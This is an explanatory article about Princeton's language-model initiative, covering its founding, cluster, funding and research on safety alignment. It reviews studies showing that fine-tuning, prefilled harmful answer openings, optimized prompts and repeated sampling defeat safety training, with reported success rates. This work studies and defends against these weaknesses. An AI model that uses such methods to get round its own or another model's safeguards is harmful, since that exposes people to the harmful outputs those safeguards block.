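# Princeton Language and Intelligence and its research on AI safety

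## How the initiative was founded, staffed, equipped and paid for

Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI) is a research initiative on large language models at Princeton University. The university launched it in September 2023, ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, with the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora as its first director. Its researchers study how language models work, help scholars in other fields use them, and look for ways to prevent the harm they can do. The work on preventing harm includes research on how easily a model's safeguards fail, much of it done with other Princeton groups and outside partners.

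A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes its answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually for a particular job. Safety training, also called safety alignment, makes a model refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is any way of getting a safety-trained model to comply with requests it learned to refuse. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so that anyone can run and retrain it.

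### The founding and the case for it

Arora and Jennifer Rexford, Princeton's provost, told the student newspaper, The Daily Princetonian, that PLI took about a year to set up and that the sudden popularity of chatbots sped up the process. Arora presented to the university's trustees in March 2023. Rexford told the trustees that AI moves so quickly that Princeton had to think about it differently from other fields and work out where it stood relative to industry. She had become provost that month, after chairing the computer science department. Arora and Meredith Martin, who directs Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, thought Rexford had probably been pivotal in getting the trustees' approval.

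PLI launched publicly on September 26, 2023, with talks by faculty from fields including computer science, psychology and classics. Rexford told the audience that the pace of progress "has surprised even the experts in the field", according to Fuller-Wright's *Princeton Language and Intelligence initiative pushes the boundaries of large AI models*. PLI had three aims: to understand large AI models at a fundamental level, to bring them into research and teaching across the disciplines, and to study their social and ethical implications while developing methods to prevent harm. Safety research was part of the third aim from the start.

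Companies were already spending far more on AI than universities. Rexford argued in Princeton Engineering's *EQuad News* (2024) that without university research, AI might develop mainly inside private labs, leaving the rest of the world unable to learn how it works or check that companies deploy it responsibly. She also told The Daily Princetonian that PLI should do work that companies have little reason to invest in, such as research in the humanities and on how to evaluate and govern language models properly. "As disinterested parties, universities can help society and government understand and manage AI," Arora said in Princeton University's *AI at Princeton*. He saw room for Princeton between closed commercial models, whose details outsiders don't know, and fully open models, which he thought in 2024 were not very good.

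Rexford's argument about incentives does not need the premise that academics are disinterested. Arora's does, and the careers of PLI's own people complicate it.

### People

Arora came to language models from the theory of computation, where he twice shared the Gödel Prize. His Princeton University faculty page, *Sanjeev Arora*, lists him as PLI's "founding director". That title could describe a current or former director, so it doesn't show whether he still held the post in December 2026. Danqi Chen, an associate professor who works on training and adapting language models, lists herself as an associate director on her home page, *Danqi Chen*. She spent the 2025–26 academic year on the technical staff of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company.

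In 2024, Princeton named Karthik Narasimhan, along with Arora and Chen, among the researchers whose expertise PLI draws on. Narasimhan co-wrote the first GPT paper during a year at OpenAI. He is now Head of Research at Sierra, which builds AI agents for customer service, and remains an associate professor at Princeton, according to Sierra's page *Karthik Narasimhan*. His own page, *Karthik R. Narasimhan*, listed him as on sabbatical from the university in late 2025.

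Postdoctoral fellows do much of the daily research. Princeton University's *Princeton Language and Intelligence Postdoctoral Research Fellowship* (2023) offered new PhDs a salary of $100,000, another $10,000 a year for research, and a one-year term that could be renewed once. The university sought people who design, study or engineer large models, and was also interested in safety, fairness and alignment. It was still recruiting PLI fellows in April 2026.

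Chen's list of her research group, *Lab*, includes six former PLI postdocs. Two became assistant professors, at Cornell and the University of Alberta, two work at Meta, one works at Cohere and one at Luma AI. All six students who finished PhDs with Chen between 2024 and 2026 now work in industry, at Meta, OpenAI, Apple, Cursor and Engram. Two of them, Tianyu Gao and Mengzhou Xia, are due to become professors at UC San Diego and Carnegie Mellon. A current student is on leave at Anthropic.

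One group's alumni are a small sample, and such moves are common in the field. Still, they somewhat weaken the case for a public counterweight to industry. PLI can keep its papers public more easily than it can keep its researchers from moving to companies. Because its leading members take posts at AI companies, the initiative is not quite disinterested in the sense Arora meant, though its members are much freer than company staff to publish unwelcome results.

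### The cluster and what it can train

PLI's main piece of equipment is a cluster of 300 Nvidia H100 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The H100 was in high demand in 2023, when Arora said that the next year's supply had already sold out. Princeton put the cluster's cost at $9.6 million, or $32,000 a chip. The cluster is in the university's computing center on the Forrestal campus and is meant for larger projects run through PLI, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Research Photo* (2024). An undated user guide, *The Della cluster and the PLI partition*, explains that researchers apply for time with a form and, once approved, send their jobs to queues reserved for PLI.

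The cluster does not seem to have grown since. Princeton University's *AI Postdoctoral Research Fellows* (2026) gives the same figure of 300 H100s, though it calls the machine the AI Lab's cluster, after the larger body that PLI had joined by then. The only hint of more GPUs is in *Training Language Models* (Lobjanidze, 2024), an account of a lecture by Chen at Columbia University, which mentions "300 and 200 GPUs" without explaining the second number.

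What can 300 of these chips do? Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. The total is therefore

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision normally used for training. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of that. At this rate the whole cluster performs about 1.2 × 10^17 operations a second, which gives the following times.

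| Training run | Operations | Time on all 300 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^17 | under 4 seconds |
| Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10^22 | about 4 days |
| Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^23 | about 12 weeks |
| A run of 10^26 operations | 10^26 | about 27 years |

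These estimates agree with what others expect of similar machines. Harvard University estimated that its expanded cluster could train the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, in less than a week and the 70-billion-parameter version in two and a half months. Meta trained both on two trillion tokens. The times in the table also assume that one job uses the whole machine, which on a shared university cluster would mean that nobody else could use it during training.

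The last row is based on a statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. So 27 years is an upper limit on the time Princeton would need to train one of those models, but even a run ten times smaller would occupy every chip it has for two years and eight months. Kaplan also credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. That is only partly encouraging for researchers with good ideas and few chips, because testing an algorithm also takes compute, which he called "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

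PLI cannot build a frontier model, so its researchers have to choose questions that do not require one. As the first row of the table shows, a single H100 could process ten million tokens, a generous fine-tuning set, in about 18 minutes if the model fitted in its memory. A researcher can retrain an open-weight model hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time, to see how each change affects its behavior. Experiments on whether fine-tuning damages safety training, the subject of a 2023 study by several Princeton researchers, need similarly little computing.

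Chen drew much the same conclusion in her Columbia lecture. She said the cluster was "in no way comparable to the industry scale" but let academics take a real part in training. She recommended three kinds of work: evaluating models that others have built, answering questions about data by training small models of two or three billion parameters, and post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. PLI's members have done well-known work of all three kinds outside safety.

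SWE-bench, which Narasimhan lists among his benchmarks, is the best-known piece of evaluation work. For *SWE-bench* (2023), Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues collected 2,294 real problems from the public records of 12 Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the fault and has to write a repair that passes the project's own tests. The best model at the time solved about 2% of the problems. By the end of 2025 the leading models were solving about four-fifths of a human-checked subset of 500, so in 2026 the benchmark does little to distinguish them.

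In *Sheared LLaMA* (2023), Xia, Gao and colleagues made small models by cutting down a larger one instead of training them from scratch. They reduced Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 2.7 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, then trained the smaller models on about 50 billion more tokens. The results beat open models of the same size with about 3% of the usual computation. By the formula above, the further training of the 2.7-billion-parameter model would take the Princeton cluster about two hours. Newer small models have long since overtaken these two, but Nvidia used a related method for its Minitron models in 2024.

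Goedel-Prover is a post-training project. In 2025, Yong Lin, then a PLI postdoc, and colleagues including Chen and Arora trained a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The first version proved 57.6% of the problems in miniF2F, a standard set drawn largely from mathematics competitions. Later that year, a successor with 8 billion parameters outperformed a 671-billion-parameter prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek on the same set. This was a striking result for a laboratory with 300 chips, because it showed that well-chosen training data could make up for a large difference in model size. Company models have since moved well beyond competition problems to open questions in research mathematics, and Goedel-Prover's value in 2026 is mainly that others can download it and study how it was made.

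### Money

At the launch, Arora announced a computing budget of $10 million, and the cluster's price of $9.6 million would account for nearly all of it. Data Center Dynamics reported that the money came mostly from Princeton's endowment. The same $9.6 million would have covered one fellow's salary and research allowance for 87 years, before benefits.

In early 2024 PLI awarded its first seed grants, small sums to get a project started, to 14 teams across the university. *CDH Postdocs Among PLI Seed Grant Awardees* (2024), from the Center for Digital Humanities at Princeton, describes three of them. Happy Buzaaba and Christiane Fellbaum set out to build test data for African languages and were working with eleven. Wouter Haverals and Martin planned to bring computer scientists and literary scholars together to work on what "style" means. Christine Roughan, with two historians, proposed shared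 tools for reading handwritten manuscripts by machine. These grants served PLI's second aim, the use of models across disciplines. By March 2026 the AI Lab was making such awards. *Princeton AI Lab Awards 18 Seed Grants for Cross-Disciplinary Research* (Cummings, 2026), written for a company that sells grant-search software, reports 18 that year. That round covered AI research in general, so the higher number is not evidence that PLI's own program grew.

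Rexford never meant the endowment to pay for all this permanently. She told The Daily Princetonian in 2023 that government agencies seldom fund a project at so early a stage, so the university would pay to get it started and federal agencies and foundations would then take over. She said it "would be a failure" if initiatives like PLI needed central support indefinitely.

Three years on, the outside grants that funders have announced appear to have gone to individual researchers, not to PLI itself. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, supports two of PLI's leading figures through its Science of Trustworthy AI program, according to its pages *Sanjeev Arora* and *Karthik Narasimhan*. Some other grants could be mistaken for PLI's. Peter Henderson, who holds posts in computer science and public affairs, and Martin won awards from a separate Schmidt program for AI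 in the humanities, according to Mercer Times' *Princeton professors receive grants for projects linking artificial intelligence with humanities research*. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks, recommended $500,000 over four years for two graduate students of the computer scientist Elad Hazan who were thinking of moving from optimization to AI alignment. Chen's group thanks many sponsors of its own, including the National Science Foundation, Google, Meta and Microsoft. By Rexford's test, the flywheel has worked for PLI's members, but it is much less clear whether it has worked for PLI itself.

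### Inside the AI Lab and DaIS

PLI was a freestanding body until autumn 2024, when it became one of three initiatives in the new Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence, or AI Lab. The other two, according to Princeton Engineering's *Initiative aims to make Princeton a leader in AI accelerated engineering*, were AI for Accelerating Invention, which applies AI to engineering, and Natural and Artificial Minds, which compares human and machine intelligence. The psychologist and computer scientist Tom Griffiths became the AI Lab's first director, as the NOMIS Foundation's *Tom Griffiths named director of new interdisciplinary Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence* reported.

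In a second reorganization, on September 1, 2026, Princeton created an academic unit called Data and Intelligent Systems (DaIS), with Griffiths and the political scientist Arthur Spirling as co-directors. The AI Lab became one of its two halves and was renamed Princeton AI, and PLI continues there. Princeton University's *Princeton strengthens its support for AI and data science scholarship* (2026) announced two more initiatives for that autumn, one on AI and society and an AI Alignment and Safety initiative under Hazan, a Princeton professor who also directs Google DeepMind's laboratory in the town. In 2024 he said he was interested in how to stop language models from helping bad actors and how to detect power-seeking behavior in the models.

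Princeton thus has a dedicated home for safety research outside PLI. Work on the subject had never been confined to PLI. In 2023 and early 2024, a seminar brought together safety researchers from several groups to discuss topics including privacy, copyright, misinformation, fine-tuning and human oversight. Princeton University's *Princeton AI Alignment and Safety and Seminar* lists the faculty organizers as Chen, Hazan, Henderson, Kai Li and Prateek Mittal of Princeton, and Dawn Song of UC Berkeley. Xiangyu Qi, Tinghao Xie and Yi Zeng helped run the seminar and also co-wrote the 2023 fine-tuning study.

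With so much overlap, a Princeton address or a PLI member among a dozen authors is poor evidence that a paper is PLI's work. The affiliations and acknowledgments printed on the paper are usually better evidence. If its authors list PLI as an affiliation, the study is at least partly PLI's work. If they only thank PLI for money or computing time, PLI supported the study. Otherwise, the credit belongs to the researchers and any groups they name, even if one of the researchers also holds a post at PLI.

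## Fine-tuning weakens safety training: the findings of 2023 and 2024

In the summer of 2023, AI companies began inviting customers to retrain their chat models. Meta released Llama 2 with a guide that recommended fine-tuning it for particular products. In August, OpenAI opened a service that let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on their own data. Both companies had put great effort into safety training, but they had designed it for models whose parameters stay fixed while people use them. People usually assumed that a model made safe before release would stay safe when a customer adapted it, so a company turning a chat model into a school tutor had little reason to check whether the tutor still refused to help with fraud.

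### What ordinary data did to two models

Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested that assumption in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023). Xiangyu Qi, Tinghao Xie and Prateek Mittal were at Princeton; Yi Zeng and Ruoxi Jia were at Virginia Tech; Pin-Yu Chen was at IBM Research; and Peter Henderson, who later moved to Princeton, was at Stanford. None of them listed PLI as an affiliation or thanked it, but PLI's papers on the subject start from their result.

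The team used Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could retrain only through OpenAI's service. Each training example had three parts: a system prompt *s* (standing instructions that come before the conversation), a user's message *u* and the desired answer *a*. Fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ in the model's parameters θ that makes the desired answers as probable as possible:

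minimize over Δθ: Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ).

p is the probability that the changed model gives answer aᵢ given sᵢ and uᵢ. The minus sign and the logarithm turn a high probability into a small penalty, and the sum adds up the penalties for all the examples. No term rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests, so it keeps refusing them only if training on the new data happens not to change that behavior. Researchers later proposed a constrained version of the objective to address this.

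To test whether safeguards survived fine-tuning, the team built HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, with 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), using the usage policy, the request and a scoring guide. The harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answers scored the full 5. It measures how readily a model complies, not how much damage its answers could do. The researchers acknowledged that judging real harm would take experts in each field.

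"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" distinguished three levels of risk by training data: openly harmful examples, innocent-looking examples meant to undo the safety training, and ordinary data from a user with no bad intentions. The first two kinds raised the harmfulness rate to as much as 92% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80% for Llama 2.

Ordinary data weakened the safety training less, but this result was more surprising because nobody had meant to weaken it. Stanford University's Alpaca and Databricks' Dolly are general collections of instructions and answers. LLaVA-Instruct is used to train language models to discuss images. The team trained on each dataset once, using Meta's recommended settings for Llama 2.

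| Model | Dataset | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ within a model because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the team used both before and after fine-tuning. Llama 2 gave fully harmful answers to 1 of 330 requests before training on Alpaca and to 53 afterward. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally weakened safety further, so a customer who chose these settings carelessly could end up with a more harmful model than the ones measured here. The fine-tuned models complied with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than with other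 harmful requests.

Tests on newer models give a more mixed picture. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports work done at the National Research Council Canada on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The researchers fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on Alpaca and Dolly, and in every case the models complied with substantially more unsafe requests afterwards. They describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to the base versions, which have not had that training. If they used those versions, part of the increase may reflect models learning to follow instructions of any kind.

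GPT-4o-mini became less harmful after the Canadian team tuned it through OpenAI's service. The team suspected that OpenAI now adds safeguards during or after tuning, because the service's log showed a safety evaluation. Qi and colleagues had told OpenAI about their results before publishing them and expected that the company might respond this way, but there is no public evidence that their warning was the reason.

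In the newest comparison, fine-tuning on ordinary data hardly weakened safety. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three newer models on a cleaned version of Alpaca and scored their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5. The averages were 1.13 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.04 for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.00 for Qwen3-4B. In 2023, fine-tuning on Alpaca had raised Llama 2's average on HEx-PHI from 1.05 to 1.79. The comparison is not exact, because the requests were different and the newer models were trained on about 1,000 examples instead of the whole dataset. Still, the 2023 rates seem to reflect the two models tested, which were typical of their time, more than a fixed effect of fine-tuning.

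Qi and colleagues offered two explanations for the damage. One was catastrophic forgetting, in which neural networks lose old skills while learning new ones. The other was a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which a model trained only on helpful answers may drift toward helping with everything. Fraser and colleagues later narrowed the first explanation by training Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly. This did far less damage than training on the original answers, so further training is not enough to cause much forgetting unless the new answers differ from what the model would have written. The second explanation remains open because the original answers may differ from the model's own in being more compliant.

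To help GPT-3.5 Turbo keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, the 2023 team mixed examples of such requests and proper refusals into the Alpaca data. The harmfulness rate, or the share of answers that were fully harmful, was 5.5% before fine-tuning and 31.8% after fine-tuning without these examples. It was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000. Adding examples lowered the rate, but doubling their number did not lower it further, and the rate remained about four times that of the original model.

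### Which harmless examples do the damage

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024), who all gave PLI as their affiliation, investigated which harmless examples weaken safety training when used for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on sets of only 100 harmless examples, gave it 520 harmful requests and measured the share of answers that GPT-3.5 scored 5 for harmfulness. That share averaged 13.0% over five runs with 100 random examples from Alpaca, and was 71.0% with the 100 that one of their methods picked out as riskiest. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples produced a slightly lower share, 65.8%, so a moderator who screened only for harmful content could have let the more damaging set through.

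Many of the riskiest examples were lists or mathematics. The rate was 39.4% with 100 randomly chosen list examples and 56.3% with 100 mathematical ones. Rewriting the answers in random examples as lists raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. Since the questions stayed the same, this is good evidence that an answer's form matters as well as its subject. The researchers suggested that such data may change how a model begins its answers, an idea that others at Princeton were developing at the same time.

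Their more reliable method scores each training example by how it would change the model's parameters. It compares the direction of that change with the average direction for a few known harmful answers and the average direction for refusals of the same requests. Examples that push the model toward the harmful answers and away from the refusals get high scores. Someone preparing a dataset could compute the scores before training, then inspect or drop the highest-scoring examples.

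The method is better at finding dangerous examples than at certifying safe ones. The lowest-scoring 100 examples from Alpaca gave a rate of just 3.8%, but those from Dolly gave 17.5%, more than the 8.2% for a random choice. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, choosing the lowest-scoring examples cut the rate from 41.0% to 19.4%. It also seems to have reduced the benefit of training, since the model's accuracy rose from 18.4% to only 19.2%, compared with 21.0% for random examples. He and colleagues called the accuracies similar, and the gap is small enough to be chance, but a customer paying for better mathematics would want a larger test to confirm that.

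How much damage particular examples do also depends on the model. In 2024, the examples chosen with Llama 2 still weakened Llama-3-8B, raising its rate to 57.0%, against 25.9% for random ones. In 2026, Wang and colleagues found that the 2024 selection did much less damage to two other models. On the same 1-to-5 scale as before, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.59 after training on it, compared with 1.13 for ordinary Alpaca data, and Qwen3-4B averaged 1.04, compared with 1.00. An auditor should therefore compute the scores on the model that is about to be trained rather than reuse an old list of suspect examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) proposes another way to score individual examples, again because toxicity filters can miss seemingly harmless ones that weaken safety training.

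### Leaving the safety instruction out of training

Another remedy changes the prompt template, the fixed wording that a developer puts around each user's message, rather than the dataset. A template can include a safety prompt, such as a reminder to be helpful but always safe. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues studied these templates in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024). Four of the six authors, including Arora, listed PLI among their affiliations.

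Developers normally use the same template in training and in use, because a model performs best on inputs that look like its training data. Lyu and colleagues saw that this practice could weaken safety. If fine-tuning makes a model more compliant, the effect should be strongest on inputs in the format used for fine-tuning, so a developer who includes the safety prompt in training may teach the model to comply even when the prompt is there. They proposed leaving the prompt out of fine-tuning and restoring it afterwards, a method they called "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". They hoped that the model, not having been fine-tuned on inputs with the prompt, would still respond to it with its original caution while keeping its new skill.

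They tested it by training models on GSM8K, then measuring the share of mathematics problems the models solved and the share of 400 harmful requests that received an answer with the worst score.

| Safety prompt in training / in use | Llama 2: harmful answers | Llama 2: mathematics | GPT-3.5: harmful answers | GPT-3.5: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning / absent | 2.75% | 20.32% | 27.25% | 71.11% |
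| No fine-tuning / present | 0.00% | 6.52% | 0.75% | 69.45% |
| Absent / absent | 11.00% | 33.39% | 22.75% | 72.71% |
| Present / present | 18.08% | 33.51% | 27.00% | 73.09% |
| Absent / present | 1.08% | 30.00% | 4.50% | 72.40% |

The fourth row shows that Llama 2 gave more harmful answers when the safety prompt was present throughout, as is usual practice, than when it was never used. Leaving the prompt out of fine-tuning and restoring it afterwards cut the rate of harmful answers from 18.08% to 1.08%. This lowered Llama 2's mathematics score by 3.5 percentage points, but the score was still well above its level before fine-tuning. GPT-3.5's mathematics score fell by less than one point, but its rate of harmful answers was still six times the rate with the safety prompt before fine-tuning.

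The pattern held for Mistral 7B and for two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of general instructions. Stopping training early gave a worse balance of safety and skill. With refusals mixed into its training data, Llama 2 rejected nearly all harmful requests that resembled those in the added examples, but it still gave harmful answers to 12% of a set of unfamiliar requests when the safety prompt was present in both training and use. Leaving the prompt out of training lowered this to 4%.

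The remedy takes almost no effort, which makes it attractive to an honest developer who runs the model and controls its template. It offers much less protection once a model's parameters are public, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the safety prompt. The third row of the table shows the result. Lyu and colleagues wrote that their understanding of why the remedy works "remains quite limited", and in 2025 Fraser and colleagues still listed the system prompt, in training and in use, among the factors that researchers needed to explore. The remedy is well supported for 2024 models, but a developer using a newer one should test it again.

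### How small changes can reverse a test's verdict

Open-weight models need safeguards that survive retraining by someone who wants to remove them. In August 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented what they called the first method to withstand the rigorous tests they considered. Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined that method and one other. Their paper lists authors from Princeton and Google and mentions no connection with PLI.

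They began by repeating the original tests with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training examples. The published results fell within the range they observed, so the earlier teams had reported their runs correctly, but in other runs of the same tests the safeguards largely failed. Switching to standard training software, slightly changing the settings, or changing the format of a question could also turn a pass into a failure. An early version of one protected model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, which is no better than guessing. When the researchers changed the prompt format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%, which showed that the model still had the knowledge.

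One failure in five runs matters more than a good average when a safeguard has to stop every attacker. The team therefore recommended that developers state exactly which changes a safeguard should withstand, design tests to break that safeguard, and repeat those tests with different seeds.

The same caution applies to research on accidental damage. Fraser and colleagues trained five copies of Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly with identical settings and found that the share of unsafe requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the random seed alone. Variation of that size could easily explain the difference between 19.7% and 22.1% in the 2023 experiment with added refusals. It is much less likely to explain Llama 2's rise from 0.3% to 16.1%, especially as both models became less safe after training on each ordinary dataset the 2023 team tried.

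Results can also depend on when researchers stop training and measure the model. In 2026, *TamperTest* introduced a framework that tracks a model's safety and abilities throughout fine-tuning, rather than only before and after, and combines the results into a single measure of resistance. Its tests of several open-weight models again found failures in existing defenses.

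## Why safety training is fragile: the first few tokens, 2024 to 2026

By early 2024, researchers knew that fine-tuning could undo safety training, but not why so little fine-tuning was enough. Those at Princeton looked for the reason first in the model's weights (its parameters) and then in its answers, where they had more success.

### How little of a model its refusals need

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in two Llama 2 chat models matters for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for following ordinary instructions. Many weights matter for both. When the team deleted the weights that mattered most for refusals, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six standard language tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. The team then deleted only the weights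 that matter for refusals but not much for anything else, about 3% of the model. The model went from refusing every harmful test request to complying with more than 90% of them, while its accuracy stayed above 0.5.

An obvious protection is to freeze the safety-critical weights during fine-tuning. It barely worked. After training on 50 examples from Alpaca, the model failed to refuse 91% of harmful requests with nothing frozen and 85% with two-thirds of its weights frozen. Freezing helped only when the training set shrank to ten examples, where it cut the rate from 53% to 23%. (The rates are higher than those of the 2023 fine-tuning study partly because Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure.)

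Wei and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning may remove safeguards so easily because the critical region is small. Their freezing experiment counts against the simplest version of that idea, in which fine-tuning does its damage by overwriting the few weights in that region, because protecting those weights did not prevent the damage. Fine-tuning seems to remove safeguards without changing them. All nine authors were at Princeton. They thanked the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, for computing time and did not mention PLI.

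### A shortcut at the start of the answer

In June 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer, and called this shallow safety alignment. The researchers, who worked at Princeton and Google DeepMind, thanked PLI for supporting the study with time on its cluster.

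To show where in an answer the change lies, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. At each position a model gives every token *v* in its vocabulary some probability of coming next. If P is the safety-trained model's distribution and Q is that of the base model, the version before chat and safety training, then

D(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v)).

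The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and its unit is the nat. Suppose for simplicity that the next token can only refuse or comply. If safety training raises the chance of a refusing first token from 0.10 to 0.99, the divergence there is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.90) ≈ 2.2 nats.

If it raises the chance of a later token from 0.5 to 0.6, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02 nats, roughly a hundredth as much.

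The team generated a harmful answer to each of the 330 HEx-PHI requests, using a version of GPT-3.5 whose safeguards they had removed. They then computed the divergence between the safety-trained and base versions of Llama 2 and of Gemma, Google's open-weight model, at each token of these answers. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than over the rest, so once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

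Such a small change can make a model look safe because refusals nearly always open with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable". A base model can already finish a sentence that starts this way. When the team supplied the opening words, harmfulness rates fell sharply in the base versions of both models.

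| Base model | No opening supplied | "I apologize" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 1.0% |

Nobody had trained these two models to refuse requests, but they had learned from ordinary text that people who apologize and say they cannot do something rarely go on to do it. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut and change only the opening of a response.

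Neither of the usual training methods penalizes the shortcut. In supervised training, the model imitates answers written by people, and nobody writes an answer that gives half a set of dangerous instructions and then refuses to continue. Reinforcement learning scores the model on answers it produces itself. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so the scores provide almost no information about how it would continue after one. The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. If the probability of the opening falls to zero, so does the product, even if the rest would be certain to follow.

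### One weakness behind several failures

If this account is right, any method that gets a model past its first few words should get harmful answers out of it. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat completed a harmful answer harmfully 42.1% of the time when given its first five tokens, and 57.0% of the time when given 40. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can control how its answers begin, and some commercial services also let customers supply the opening. Automated searches for prompts that defeat a safeguard are usually designed only to produce an agreeable first phrase. Sampling many answers to the same prompt can also succeed by luck, since one unusual first token may be enough.

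A single refusal is also unreliable, because the model may comply if sampled again. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) examined four small open-weight models that refused all 100 harmful requests when they always chose the most likely next token. The researchers then followed the likely alternatives and added up the probability of those that turned harmful. The total was 0.4% for two Qwen2.5 models and 21.1% for Mistral-7B. Under the most effective of 18 known jailbreak templates, it was about 91% for the Qwen models and 78% for Mistral. A model can therefore be less likely than another to comply with a plain harmful request but more likely to comply when the request is put in a jailbreak template.

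The same weakness helps explain why fine-tuning damages safety so quickly. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 openly harmful examples, its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two parameter updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens, because it had given those tokens of the new answers the lowest probability and they therefore had the largest effect on each update.

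Ordinary data produced a milder version of this. Chat models learn to greet harmless requests with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the answers in most task datasets have no greeting. The mismatch causes large early updates, and the team suspected that these also affected how the model begins its refusals. Training on SAMSum, a set of conversation summaries, raised the harmfulness rate to 22.1% in the first ten updates and by only 3.4 points more in the remaining 600 or so. The explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the earlier finding by He, Xia and Henderson that training on lists and mathematics is unusually damaging to safety, since those answers also tend to begin without a greeting.

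### Teaching a model to turn back

As a first remedy, Qi and colleagues trained the model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer, a case that normal safety data leaves out. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the model learned to refuse at once, and the other half it was given the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to refuse from there, even in mid-sentence. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on harmless Alpaca questions paired with its own earlier answers.

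| Test of Llama-2-7B-Chat on HEx-PHI | Harmful before remedy | Harmful after remedy |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Worst of many samples with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| After fine-tuning on SAMSum | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

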